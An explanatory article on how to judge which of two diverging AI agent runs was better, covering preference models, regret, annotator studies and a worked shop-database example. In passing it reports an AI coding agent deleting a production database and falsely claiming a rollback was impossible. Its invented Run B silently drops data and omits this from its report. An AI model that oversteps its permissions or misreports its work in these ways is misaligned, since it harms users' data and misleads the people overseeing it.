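# How to compare two AI agent runs that end in very different situations

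## Two agent runs, a shared start and the judge's task

Comparing agent runs means deciding which of two attempts by an AI agent at the same task was better. An AI agent is a language model that can act by calling tools, such as a web browser or a command line. It reads what the tools return and chooses its next step, often dozens of times before it stops. Because an agent rarely takes the same path twice, developers give it a task several times and ask a person or a second model to compare the attempts. Those comparisons are used in published rankings and to train new models. They are difficult to make because two attempts that begin identically can end in very different situations. For instance, one may leave the job unfinished but in good order, while the other finishes it with a hidden fault.

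### What a run contains

A *run* is the full record of one attempt: the agent's messages, its actions and what the environment returned. Research papers mostly call it a trajectory. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes it as a chain that starts with the fixed instructions and the user's request. The model then generates a response, which may contain reasoning, text and a tool call, and the environment returns a result. These two steps alternate until the agent stops. Each response depends on everything before it, including tool results.

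The *end state* is the condition of the environment when the run stops, and it can differ from what the agent reports. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers who test agents, gives the example of an agent whose last message says it has booked a flight. The outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation. An agent can also report a worse end state than the real one. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes a July 2025 case in which a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted an application's production database and then told the user that a rollback was impossible. The platform's rollback restored the data. A judge who reads only the agents' messages could wrongly conclude that the flight was booked or that the data was permanently lost.

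Even the agent does not see the whole state it is changing. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that operate ordinary desktop computers, defines the state as the whole computer and an observation as what a screenshot shows of it. It also treats the state that follows an action as a matter of probability. The record of a run holds observations, so a file that no screenshot shows can disappear without leaving a trace there.

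### Why two runs of one task drift apart

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally draws each token at random from the likely candidates. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how soon this makes two runs differ. They collected 60,000 runs of three open models on 500 programming tasks, and found the first difference within the first 1% of a run's length. For one agent, the median first difference came at the fifth token. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which should make the model always choose the most likely token, moved that median only to the 56th token, because rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still affect the choice between tokens that are almost equally likely.

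In one pair of runs, the task was to add a method to a class in the web framework Django. The two agents' reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one agent wrote "Let me search", looked inside a single file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the file. The other wrote "Let me check", searched a whole directory and solved the task.

Many differences in wording don't change what the agent does, though. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) compared actions instead of tokens. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, using three tools (search, retrieve a document, give the answer). Ten runs produced an average of 2.3 distinct action sequences for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B, with the other two models in between. Llama's runs split at the second step on half of the questions, compared with only 4 to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. For a judge, the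 split in actions matters more than the first difference in wording. The opening that two runs share is their *prefix*, the step at which they first differ is the *fork point*, and runs that continue from the same fork point are *sibling runs*.

Mehta's agents searched a fixed set of documents, so the variation came from the models alone. In other settings the environment also adds variation, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues list pop-ups, interface changes and slow responses as sources. The agent also changes the environment as it works, so an early choice can affect much later steps. Once a command has overwritten a file, no later step can read the old version, however well the model reasons. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a set of professional tasks in business software, scores varied most between runs on complex tasks that span several applications. Its developers attribute this to the larger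 number of decision points, which give an early divergence more chances to grow.

Results vary accordingly. In *AgentLens* (2026), researchers ran one coding agent five times on 32 test points, and 16 of the points passed in some runs and failed in others. The researchers had chosen a middling model to see such variation. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave agents the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-model combinations 52 times. The typical standard deviation among identical runs was 0.0107 on their accuracy measure, larger than the spread of 0.0095 between the six averages.

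Luck can also affect the very end of a run. *Divergent Paths* (2026) took runs in which an agent works towards a medical diagnosis, kept the whole history and had the model generate only the final diagnosis again. In 17 to 34% of the runs, depending on the model, the same history led to both right and wrong diagnoses. The study chose cases with mixed outcomes, so the share among ordinary cases is probably lower. Still, a judge who favours whichever run ended correctly will sometimes be rewarding luck.

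### Two chat answers and two runs

Much of the practice of asking which of two AI outputs is better comes from chatbots, where a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The person can see both answers in full, and both leave the user in the same situation with nothing else changed, so the preference is about the text. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which a GPT-4-based judge agreed with human votes on such pairs more than 80% of the time.

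Two agent runs leave the user in different situations. For example, one agent may have sent an email that the other only drafted. A judge's preference reflects both how each agent worked and the situation it left behind, and nobody can tell from a single click how much each factor counted. Long runs make this harder because most of what they contain has no bearing on success. Comparing chat answers is different because the judge does not have to inspect a changed database, though a chat answer can still lead its reader to do something drastic.

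### What the judgements are for

One use of comparing runs is to rank agents, in benchmarks or in public arenas where users vote between two of them. Agents often tie when judged on success alone, because both succeed or both fail. In *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, Diaz (2026) found ties in roughly 75% of comparisons across several benchmarks, and in roughly 35% once the measure also considered when each run made progress. A ranking also needs many runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that when each combination of agent and model had only three runs, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

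Picking the best of several attempts is easier than ranking agents. In the same experiment, three attempts were too few to rank the agents, but the best of three reliably beat a single attempt. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, and they included the seven highest scores, so they had to be excluded before the selection. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues raised the success rate of agents running on GPT-5 from 62.6% to 69.9% by letting a model choose among ten attempts.

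Judgements also become training data. A developer can train an agent only on the runs that a judge approves, or use the judgement as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that receives a high numerical reward more likely. The developer can also first train a *reward model*, which learns from judgements to predict how good a response or run is and can then grade any number of new runs. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) is a benchmark for such reward models, built from preferences between whole runs. Mistakes in judgement probably do the most harm in training, because a consistent mistake in the labels teaches the agent to behave in the way the judge wrongly favoured, whereas a mistake in picking among attempts gives one user a worse result.

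### Choices, scores and agreement

The *judge* is the person or model that compares or scores runs. In a *pairwise judgement*, the judge sees two runs together and chooses between them. A *pointwise score* is a grade for one run on its own. Developers combine the two. *Aligning Agents via Planning* used a panel of three model judges to score each run from 1 to 5, built pairs from the scores, and then used another model judge to compare the two runs in each pair directly. It kept only the pairs on which both methods agreed.

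*State value*, a third quantity, is the average final result when a given agent or person, π, takes over in state s. It is written V(s, π) and depends on who takes over as well as on the state. A half-repaired database has a higher state value if an engineer who knows it takes over than if the agent that just broke it continues.

Turning many pairwise choices into scores takes a model of how judges choose, and the usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which takes its name from two statisticians of the 1950s. Labels of the kind that *TrustRoboReward* (2026) collects for videos of robots at work (A wins, B wins or a tie) are its natural input. The model gives each run a score s and sets

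P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model predicts that judges will choose A 73% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the judges' actual choices most probable. In a reward model, a neural network computes the score s from the text of the run, and training adjusts the network to make those choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Any two runs must also either tie or have one score higher than the other, so the model cannot represent two runs as incomparable.

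Labels are worth little if two judges would give different ones. Lù and colleagues had a second annotator review one agent's runs on one benchmark, and the two annotators agreed on success in 89.3% of cases. A bare percentage flatters the annotators when one answer is much commoner than the other. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

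Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With 89.3% agreement, kappa would be 0.79 if both annotators called half of the runs successful. It would be 0.41 if both called 90% of the runs failures, because two people who answered "failure" that often at random would agree 82% of the time.

### The shop's database

An agent has to move every table in an online shop's database to a new layout and leave the shop's software working. It does this at night, while the shop takes no orders. In the first ten steps, the agent reads the tables, makes a backup, writes a migration script and starts it. The script fails halfway, leaving some tables in the new layout and some in the old. Two runs continue from this point.

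In Run A, the agent restores the backup, which returns the database to its state at the start of the night. It then converts one table at a time and compares the contents before and after. This is slow, so the work is only nearly done when the agent reaches its step limit, but no data is missing.

In Run B the agent patches the live database in place, fixing each error as it comes up, and finishes the task. All tests pass, but a column of old order notes is gone. The agent assumed it was a leftover and didn't carry it over, and the tests cover only the new layout, so they don't check for it. The notes remain in the backup for as long as the shop keeps it, but the agent's closing message doesn't mention them, so nobody knows to look for them.

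The story is invented, but its parts are ordinary. Kaya and colleagues used a synthetic shop to test database systems against 22 standard mistakes, one of which is a migration that fails midway. The systems differ, among other things, in whether they can automatically undo a failed change of layout. In *AptMQL-Bench*, Nguyen, Rezvani and Vujanic (2026) used coding agents to move 21 databases to another type of database. They describe how an agent may overlook columns of a wide table or leave out data it judges obsolete. Checks that start from the new design cannot catch this, so they added a script that takes every old column and searches for its values in the new database. Agents also often fail to report damage, at least among the small open models that Kaya and colleagues ran. In at least a fifth of the harmful trials, a reader could not have learned from the agent what it had done, usually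 because the agent ran out of allowed steps before writing a report.

Which run was better depends first on what "better" means. An annotator who looks for finished work may choose B, while one who looks for careful handling may choose A. A third may judge by the rewards collected along the way (the partial return), how far the decisions fell short of the best available ones (the regret), or the prospects of the state that the agent reached. Some instructions define "better" in advance. Annotators for *RideWay* (2026) are told that both conversations succeeded and judge only which agent took fewer avoidable detours. Those for *PADMÉ* (2026) judge one named criterion and are warned that a conversation can fail the task and still win on that criterion.

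If the shop compares only the end states, there may still be no way to rank them. Run A left some work unfinished but kept the data intact, while run B finished the work but lost a column of old notes. How many hours of work those notes are worth depends on whether anyone will ever need them. *PADMÉ* has its annotators choose one side even in such cases and mark the choice as a guess. *TrustRoboReward* allows a tie only if both videos show the same level of completion, which the shop's two runs do not. Neither form lets annotators record that they see a large difference but can't say which result is better.

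A different design might have produced a clearer label. The two runs diverge at one decision, restore or patch, but a verdict on the whole runs also covers everything the agent did afterwards. The developer could have asked only about step eleven, continued several times from each choice and counted how often the migration ended well, or given both end states to the same engineer and timed the repairs. These methods all take more work than a click, and they measure somewhat different things.

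## What a preference between two runs can mean

The shop's annotators may each mean something different by "better", and researchers who train AI systems on human preferences have a formula for each meaning. They developed these formulas mostly on simulated robots and small games, where a program gives a number, the *reward*, after every step. Agent runs seldom come with such numbers, so somebody has to assign a value to a step or a lost column before using any of the formulas.

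### The formulas

Suppose a segment of a run has n steps, starting in state s₀ and ending in state sₙ. At step t, the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ and receives reward rₜ. V\*(s) is the average total reward from state s onward if the best possible decision-maker takes over there. Q\*(s, a) is the average total reward if the agent takes action a in s and that decision-maker takes over afterwards. Q\*(s, a) equals V\*(s) if a is a best action in s and is lower otherwise.

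partial return = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁

change in expected return = partial return + V\*(sₙ) − V\*(s₀)

regret = [V\*(s₀) − Q\*(s₀, a₀)] + … + [V\*(sₙ₋₁) − Q\*(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)]

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(sₙ)

The V in the last line has no star because it stands for what the judge believes about the future, whether or not that belief is correct. Any of the four quantities can be the score in the Bradley-Terry model's logistic curve, but regret takes a minus sign because less of it is better.

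Most work on preference learning has assumed partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argued against it in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, using the example of two cars near a brick wall. One car is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it yet, so it has lost nothing. The other scrapes the wall while escaping a likely crash and receives a small penalty. Partial return favours the first car, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would pick the second. They proposed regret as a better account of human choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) later treated change in expected return as a separate interpretation. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) proposed the bootstrapped return as a model of choice in their paper *Choice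 Between Partial Trajectories*.

### The shop's fork in numbers

The fork is the half-finished migration after step ten. Suppose each further step subtracts 1 from a run's value and the fork state is worth 70, so the best available continuation would yield 70 on average after those subtractions. Run A restores the backup and takes 20 steps to reach a state worth 80. Run B patches the live database in 8 steps. Patching has an 80% chance of leading to a state worth 85, with everything working and nothing missing, and a 20% chance of leading to a state worth 30, which is what happened in Run B. To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats each continuation as one decision, restore or patch.

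The partial returns are −20 and −8. For the change in expected return, add the value of the end state and subtract 70:

Run A: −20 + 80 − 70 = −10

Run B: −8 + 30 − 70 = −48

Regret depends on what each choice was worth before anyone knew how it would turn out. Restoring was worth −20 + 80 = 60. Patching was worth −8 + 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 30 = 66. The best choice was worth 70, so the regret is 10 for restoring and 4 for patching.

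| Reading | Run A | Run B | Preferred run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −20 | −8 | B |
| Change in expected return | −10 | −48 | A |
| Regret (lower is better) | 10 | 4 | B |

The label can change with the question. Partial return favours run B because it lost little reward along the way, and regret favours it because patching was a reasonable gamble. Run B's change of −48 consists of −4 for the decision and −44 for bad luck. Had the patch gone well, the change would have been +7, made up of the same −4 and +11 for good luck. Weighted by their probabilities, the two luck terms sum to zero.

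The probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to each label depends on the scale of the scores, which researchers fit to data. If ten points here count as one point in the formula, judges who go by partial return choose run B 77% of the time, and those who go by regret choose it 65% of the time. Those who go by change in expected return choose run A 98% of the time.

The better choice also depends on the penalty for each step. With a penalty of 1 point, patching has the higher expected score. With any penalty below 0.5, restoring does, because its 12 extra steps then subtract less than the 6 points by which its end state beats the average result of patching. An annotator who gives machine time almost no weight will therefore also pick run A when judging by regret, and the label won't show why.

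Treating run B as one decision also hides where it went wrong. Suppose the agent could have spent one more step checking the column before dropping it, and would then always have reached the state worth 85. Patching with that check is worth −9 + 85 = 76, so the value of the fork rises from 70 to 76. Run A's regret rises to 16 and run B's to 10. The gap is still 6, so the preferred run does not change. But all of run B's regret now comes from dropping the column without checking it, and none from choosing to patch. A developer who wants to correct the agent needs to know this, and a preference between the two runs does not show it.

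### What a shared start cancels

Two sibling runs begin at the same fork point, and this makes one of the hard quantities disappear. Write R for a run's partial return and e for its end state. The difference between the two changes in expected return is

[R(A) + V\*(e(A)) − V\*(s₀)] − [R(B) + V\*(e(B)) − V\*(s₀)]

Since V\*(s₀) appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, it drops out and leaves

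[R(A) − R(B)] + [V\*(e(A)) − V\*(e(B))]

For the shop, this is (−20 + 8) + (80 − 30) = 38, which equals the gap between −10 and −48. The calculation doesn't require knowing that the fork was worth 70. The same is true of regret, where a judge only has to compare 66 with 60.

The cancellation spares the judge from valuing the state that both runs had in common, but that value was probably less disputed than the values of the two end states. To get the 50 in the gap, the judge still has to value those two very different states, an unfinished migration with all its data and a finished one without the order notes. Anyone can work out the other part of the gap, the −12, by counting steps.

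A shared end state has the opposite effect. If two runs stop in the same state, their end-state values cancel, and if the runs are siblings, only their partial returns remain to compare. Marklund and Van Roy found in simulation that a program needs fewer choices to recover a person's goals when the two runs in each pair end in the same state. Runs that have drifted apart seldom do, though two successful runs of a small task may come close.

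### When the readings agree

According to Knox and colleagues, the first three readings give the same label if both stretches start in the same state and end in terminal states, and the transitions are deterministic.

Transitions are deterministic if an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Then Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) is rₜ + V\*(sₜ₊₁), and the intermediate state values in the regret sum cancel, leaving V\*(s₀) − partial return − V\*(sₙ). This is the change in expected return with its sign reversed, so judging a run by its decisions is equivalent to judging it by its results.

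A state is terminal if no reward can follow it, so its value is zero. If two stretches start in the same state and both end in terminal states, only their partial returns distinguish them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses simulated labels instead of human ones, relies on this kind of equivalence. It compares whole runs instead of short stretches, so it can label each pair by comparing the two sums of rewards.

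The world carries on after an agent stops, so the last state of a run isn't really terminal. The shop opens in the morning and has to work with the database as the run left it. A benchmark handles this by giving a final reward, such as a point for passing the tests, that is meant to cover everything that follows. Whoever wrote the tests therefore decides how much the end state is worth. The shop's tests don't check for the order notes, so run B would get full marks.

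The choice of reading matters little for chat answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that preference training of language models has mostly dealt with single-step decisions, for which the differences between the readings largely disappear. A developer who reuses a chat annotation form for agent runs has to make a choice that they could safely ignore before.

### The judge's beliefs about what follows

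V\* is the value under perfect play. No annotator has access to it, so Marklund and Van Roy replace it with the judge's own expectation. Their example is a robot that should reach a treasure quickly, with each step reducing its reward by 1. One path takes two steps towards the treasure, and another takes one step the other way, to the left edge of the grid. Two people who want the same thing from the robot can prefer different paths. Someone who believes that the left edge is a dead end prefers the first, while someone who believes that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right prefers the second.

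Suppose a program uses regret to learn from the second person's choices and assumes the person knows that the grid does not wrap around. It can then explain the choice only by inferring that the person likes the left edge. The bootstrapped model estimates both the rewards and the person's expectations, so it can attribute the odd choice to a false belief. Marklund and Van Roy tested this model with two simulated people on a 5-by-5 grid, one of whom believed that the robot could pass through walls. It recovered the same goal from both, but needed roughly 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a world with 25 positions.

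The shop's annotators can disagree in this way. One reads run B's closing message, believes it and values the end state at 85. The bootstrapped returns are then −8 + 85 = 77 for run B and −20 + 80 = 60 for run A, so this annotator picks B. Another notices the missing column, values run B's end state at 30, gets −8 + 30 = 22 for run B and picks A. Both answered the same question with the same priorities, but a developer who sees only the two labels would probably conclude that one of them cares more about finished work.

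Later papers have taken up the idea that people look ahead. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models people's choices with the bootstrapped return, which counts anticipated reward as well as reward already collected. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people imagine how an unfinished piece of reasoning will continue, and may prefer the piece with the more promising continuation even if neither has earned any reward yet. It therefore proposes a regret-based method for language models. *SP3O* (2026) points out that regret requires the evaluator to know, or be able to estimate, how far each action falls short of the best one, and suggests a model between partial return and regret that assumes less.

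### What people did in a grid world

Knox and colleagues tested which formula predicts human choices. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and taught them to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars of pretend money, and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, a coin added 1, and a roadblock subtracted 1. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long, and could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". Of 143 people, the researchers removed 58 who did badly on a comprehension test and 35 who had ever preferred hitting a sheep. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 usable preferences.

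Knox and colleagues measured each formula's average prediction error using cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. Guessing scores 0.69, while partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57. Regret did best, but the typical probability it gave to the choice people actually made was only 56%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. The researchers had picked many of the pairs because the two formulas disagree on them, so ordinary pairs would probably separate the formulas less.

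They then fitted a weight for each ingredient to the data. With the weight of the collected rewards set to 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 for the end state and −0.53 for the start state, and the loss fell to 0.55. People in this study cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about the rewards it collected on the way, and they corrected for where it had started only about half as much as they would under the regret formula.

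The grid had no chance events, so regret and change in expected return were the same number apart from the sign. The study therefore can't separate judgments of the van's decisions from judgments of its prospects, though it does show that people look beyond the rewards in the clip. The participants had also just learned every rule of a small world, so they could see which action was best much more easily than an annotator reading a 200-step terminal log.

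### What perfect labels would reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked whether a program could work out what people wanted if they followed one of these formulas exactly and labelled every possible pair infinitely often. They call a preference model *identifiable* if these labels always determine a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. They proved that the regret model is identifiable, because stretches made up only of best actions have zero regret and all others have more. The labels therefore show which stretches have the least regret, and so which actions are best in every state.

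Partial return fails in at least three situations, one of which involves chance. An agent can choose a safe option with a reward of 0, or a gamble with equal chances of a prize or a reward of −10. It should gamble if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Judges who go strictly by partial return rank the outcomes the same way in both cases (winning, then playing safe, then losing), so no number of labels is enough to determine which choice is right.

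The shop's choice between patching and restoring has the same structure. Judges who compare results will prefer a patched run to a restored one whenever the patch goes well, which is 80% of the time. If the bad outcome were worth −70 instead of 30, patching would be worth only 46 on average, against 60 for restoring, but it would still win 80% of the comparisons. A developer who counted votes would train the agent to patch. Judges' hesitation can reveal some of this difference in value, because they should be surer about large differences than small ones, but the result then depends on their hesitation following the logistic curve exactly.

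Partial return can also fail when both stretches in every pair have the same number of steps. Adding a constant to the reward for each step then changes both partial returns equally, so every label stays the same. But the constant can change the best behaviour, since an agent that gets −1 per step should finish quickly and one that gets +1 per step should never finish. In the grid-world data, without the pairs in which one stretch ended early, the behaviour that Knox and colleagues learned through partial return scored −12.7, on a scale where 0 is random movement and 1 is perfect. The behaviour learned through regret from the same labels scored 0.999. With the early endings included and enough data, both formulas led to nearly perfect behaviour.

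The last failure occurs when each stretch is a single step long, as in most chat comparisons. Labels on such stretches contain no information about how much weight to give later rewards relative to immediate ones, so the developer has to choose that weight.

### Unequal lengths and different starts

Both studies of human choices define their models for pairs of equal length, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also assume a common starting point. Two agent runs often differ in length and sometimes in starting point.

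Unequal lengths are partly an advantage, since they fixed the problem with partial return in the grid world. But they also make the label depend on the penalty for each step. Run A took 12 more steps than run B, so each additional point of penalty per step shifts the comparison by 12 points in B's favor. If annotators aren't given a penalty, they will each use their own.

Different starting states matter when a developer cuts segments from the middle of runs and pairs them. Suppose run C starts in a state worth 90 and, after ten steps that each subtract 1 from the return, ends in a state worth 80. Its bootstrapped return is 70, which is higher than run A's 60, although run C made a good situation worse. Change in expected return ranks A higher, at −10 against −20 for C. People in the van study gave the start state half weight, which suggests that annotators will judge somewhere between these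 two measures and partly reward a run for starting in a good state. Pairing siblings removes the problem, as does pairing two complete runs of a task that started with the environment in the same state.

### Getting annotators to use one reading

If people mix the readings by default, a developer can try to steer them toward one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in controlled experiments, again with vans on grids.

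In the first experiment, the researchers displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to the clip, without telling people to use that number. Each group had about 40 people. This tests the idea only in principle, since a developer who already had the true numbers would not need annotators.

In the second, they taught groups of ten people to calculate one of the quantities and corrected their practice on sample pairs. Because the grid had no chance events and the clips started in the same place, the regret group could learn a simpler calculation, adding the score so far to the best score still to come. The control group received no such training.

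The third experiment changed only the question on the screen, and each group had nine people. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The question for partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the question for regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the share of labels in the control and treatment groups that matched the intended reading. It includes two follow-up experiments with ten people per group.

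| Treatment | Intended reading | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new domain | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new domain | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
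| Rewording the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Rewording, in a grid with chance events | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Rewording, in a grid with chance events | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Showing the numbers worked best, and training worked nearly as well. Rewording helped for partial return but had almost no effect for regret. This is discouraging for long agent runs, because rewording is the easiest of the three, and someone has to estimate the numbers before they can be shown, for instance by continuing several times from each end state.

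Results in a new domain matter most in practice, because a company would train its annotators on examples and then give them unfamiliar tasks. The researchers taught people with delivery vans and then tested them on a spaceship game with different rewards. Training in partial return still influenced people's labels in the new game, but training in regret had no effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue was the reason. On a seven-point scale from "very easy" to "very difficult", the regret group rated staying focused at 2.4 and the partial-return group at 1.2. The regret group was also less confident about calculating its quantity, even though it agreed more with the principle behind it. Untrained people's labels already matched regret 72.9% of the time, which may also have left less room to improve. Even so, a program that learned from the regret group's labels arrived at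 good behaviour more often than one that learned from the control group's.

Of these experiments, the grid with chance events is closest to the shop's problem, because a good decision can end badly. The van could enter tunnels that led to a random exit. The question meant to elicit change in expected return was "Which path do you prefer to start with?" It barely moved people towards that reading and, by the researchers' statistical measure, unintentionally shifted their labels significantly towards regret. The question about decision-making lowered agreement with regret, though with ten people per group the drop could be due to chance. A developer should not assume that annotators answer a question as its author meant it.

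### Luck and blame

One reason people find it hard to judge decisions separately from results is *outcome bias*, the tendency to rate the same decision more favourably when it turns out well than when it turns out badly. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described it in 1988, and their first experiment had only 20 participants. In 2023, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated that experiment with 692 people and a plan registered in advance, and reported the results in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. The original participants had each judged both good and bad outcomes, but each new participant saw only one kind, so no one could compare the two. The study found a bias in the same direction. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only repetition on record and counts it as successful.

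In the shop example, outcome bias would pull judgments of the decisions towards judgments of the results. A judge who knows that the order notes are gone will be tempted to say that agent A decided better, even if patching was the better gamble. If run B had been lucky, the same judge would probably have praised it for speed. The repeated diagnoses in *Divergent Paths* showed that real runs contain this kind of luck. Aiyer and colleagues' experiment did not involve reading agent logs, so the size of the effect on people who label them is unknown, but there is little reason to expect those people to be immune.

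A developer can hide the results by showing the judge only the two proposed actions and the record up to the point where the runs diverge, then asking which action is better given what the agent could have known. The judge has to estimate how each action would usually turn out, which is difficult, but doesn't know which one happened to fail.

### Choosing the question

Partial return is the right basis for comparing two runs when their end states are equivalent and only the route differs. If two agents have both completed the migration with all data intact, the shop can ask which run cost less. This is the case for the annotators of *RideWay*, who judge only detours. When the end states differ, comparing runs by partial return rewards an agent for stopping early or leaving the expensive part undone.

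Change in expected return suits anyone who has to live with the result. Knowing that the gamble was sound doesn't help a user whose data are gone. This measure is also a fair way to report what a particular run achieved. If the shop only has to decide which of the two databases to open with in the morning, it can ignore the steps too, because both runs have already taken them. It compares 80 with 30 and chooses run A's database. A natural wording of the question would be "Which of these two situations would you rather take over?", together with a statement of who will take over.

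Regret is the better target for training, and for ranking agents by skill, because the agent will face similar choices again and its luck will vary. Over many migrations, patching averages 66 and restoring averages 60. A developer could also estimate this difference without asking about decisions, by running both continuations many times and averaging their scores. Counting votes between single pairs would not recover it, as the −70 version of the gamble shows. All of this assumes that the values already include the shop's attitude to risk. An owner who would give up a lot of speed to avoid any chance of losing data should value the bad outcome well below 30, and restoring may then be the better choice by regret too.

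The bootstrapped return mainly describes what annotators can give when asked about results, rather than a question to ask them. It is the safer assumption when annotators understand the goal better than they understand the system. For example, a shop owner may know what the order notes are for but be unable to read a migration script. Having such annotators write down what they expect to happen next helps keep a wrong belief about the database from being mistaken for a preference.

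Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting labels under more than one reading. In their lottery example, winning is better than losing when people judge results, but buying the ticket was a mistake when they judge decisions. For the shop, that would mean labelling each pair twice, once for which database the owner would rather have and once for which choice the agent should make next time. A labeller could prefer run A on the first question and run B on the second without contradiction.

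## When two outcomes cannot be ranked

Asking which database the shop owner would rather have only works if the owner has a preference. The values of 80 and 30 for the two end states already included a judgment about how much the missing order notes matter. Suppose the owner can't make that judgment, because nobody knows how to weigh the morning it would take to finish run A's migration against years of notes about customers. Then the owner can't call either database better.

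### Why a judge may hesitate

Some pairs of runs are easier to rank than they look. If one run does the task and the other doesn't, it is easy to label the better one once somebody has decided what counts as doing the task. If both runs do it, the one that uses fewer resources is better, but the choice can still be hard when, for example, one run takes more machine time and the other interrupts the owner more.

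Other pairs are hard to rank because the annotator lacks information. For example, losing the order notes matters less if someone can still recover them from a backup, but the annotator may not know how long the shop keeps its backups. They could find out by checking one setting.

The shop's two runs are hard to compare for a different reason. Each is better on a criterion that matters. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even an exact forecast of both futures would probably not have made his choice easy. If an annotation form offers only "A" and "B", the developer can't tell whether a comparison was hard because a fact was missing or because the criteria conflicted.

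### Passing the tests and satisfying a reviewer

Even deciding whether a run did the task can be hard. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 issues from real software projects, and an agent solves an issue if its change to the code passes the tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

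That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. When they reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had once adopted, they accepted only 68%. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject a different but valid solution. METR found this on one of 27 issues in a small check of changes that had failed.

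The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the problem, some because they broke other code, and some because they were badly written, even though they worked. Whether a run "does the task" therefore depends on several criteria, and a test suite like the shop's covers only some of them.

### The small-improvement test

Standard theories of choice assume *completeness*, which means that for any two options, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) shows that much of the theory still holds without this assumption. Preferred options still get higher numbers, but an option can now have a higher number without being preferred. If the shop owner's preferences are incomplete, run A may score 5 and run B may score 4 even though the owner cannot rank them.

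The small-improvement argument (Chang 2002, *The Possibility of Parity*) can show whether two options are equally good. Let run A+ be run A with one more table converted before the agent hits its step limit.

1. Run A is neither better nor worse than run B.
2. Run A+ is better than run A.
3. Run A+ is not better than run B.
4. So runs A and B are not equally good, because anything better than A would then also be better than B.

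If the owner accepts the first three statements, neither outcome is better than the other, and they aren't equally good either. Every comparison must be in the same respect, here the state of the shop's database in the morning. Chang allows that respect to be just a list of criteria.

A judge who can't see small differences could give the same answers. Suppose the runs' true values are 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.2 for A+, and the judge notices only differences of at least 1. The judge will prefer A+ to A and see no difference in the other two pairs. A developer can guard against this by making the improvement from A to A+ more than twice the smallest difference the judge notices. If all three runs lay on one scale, a judge who saw no difference between A and B would then notice that A+ is better than B. This check can still fail, because differences between two very dissimilar runs may be harder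 to notice than differences between two similar ones.

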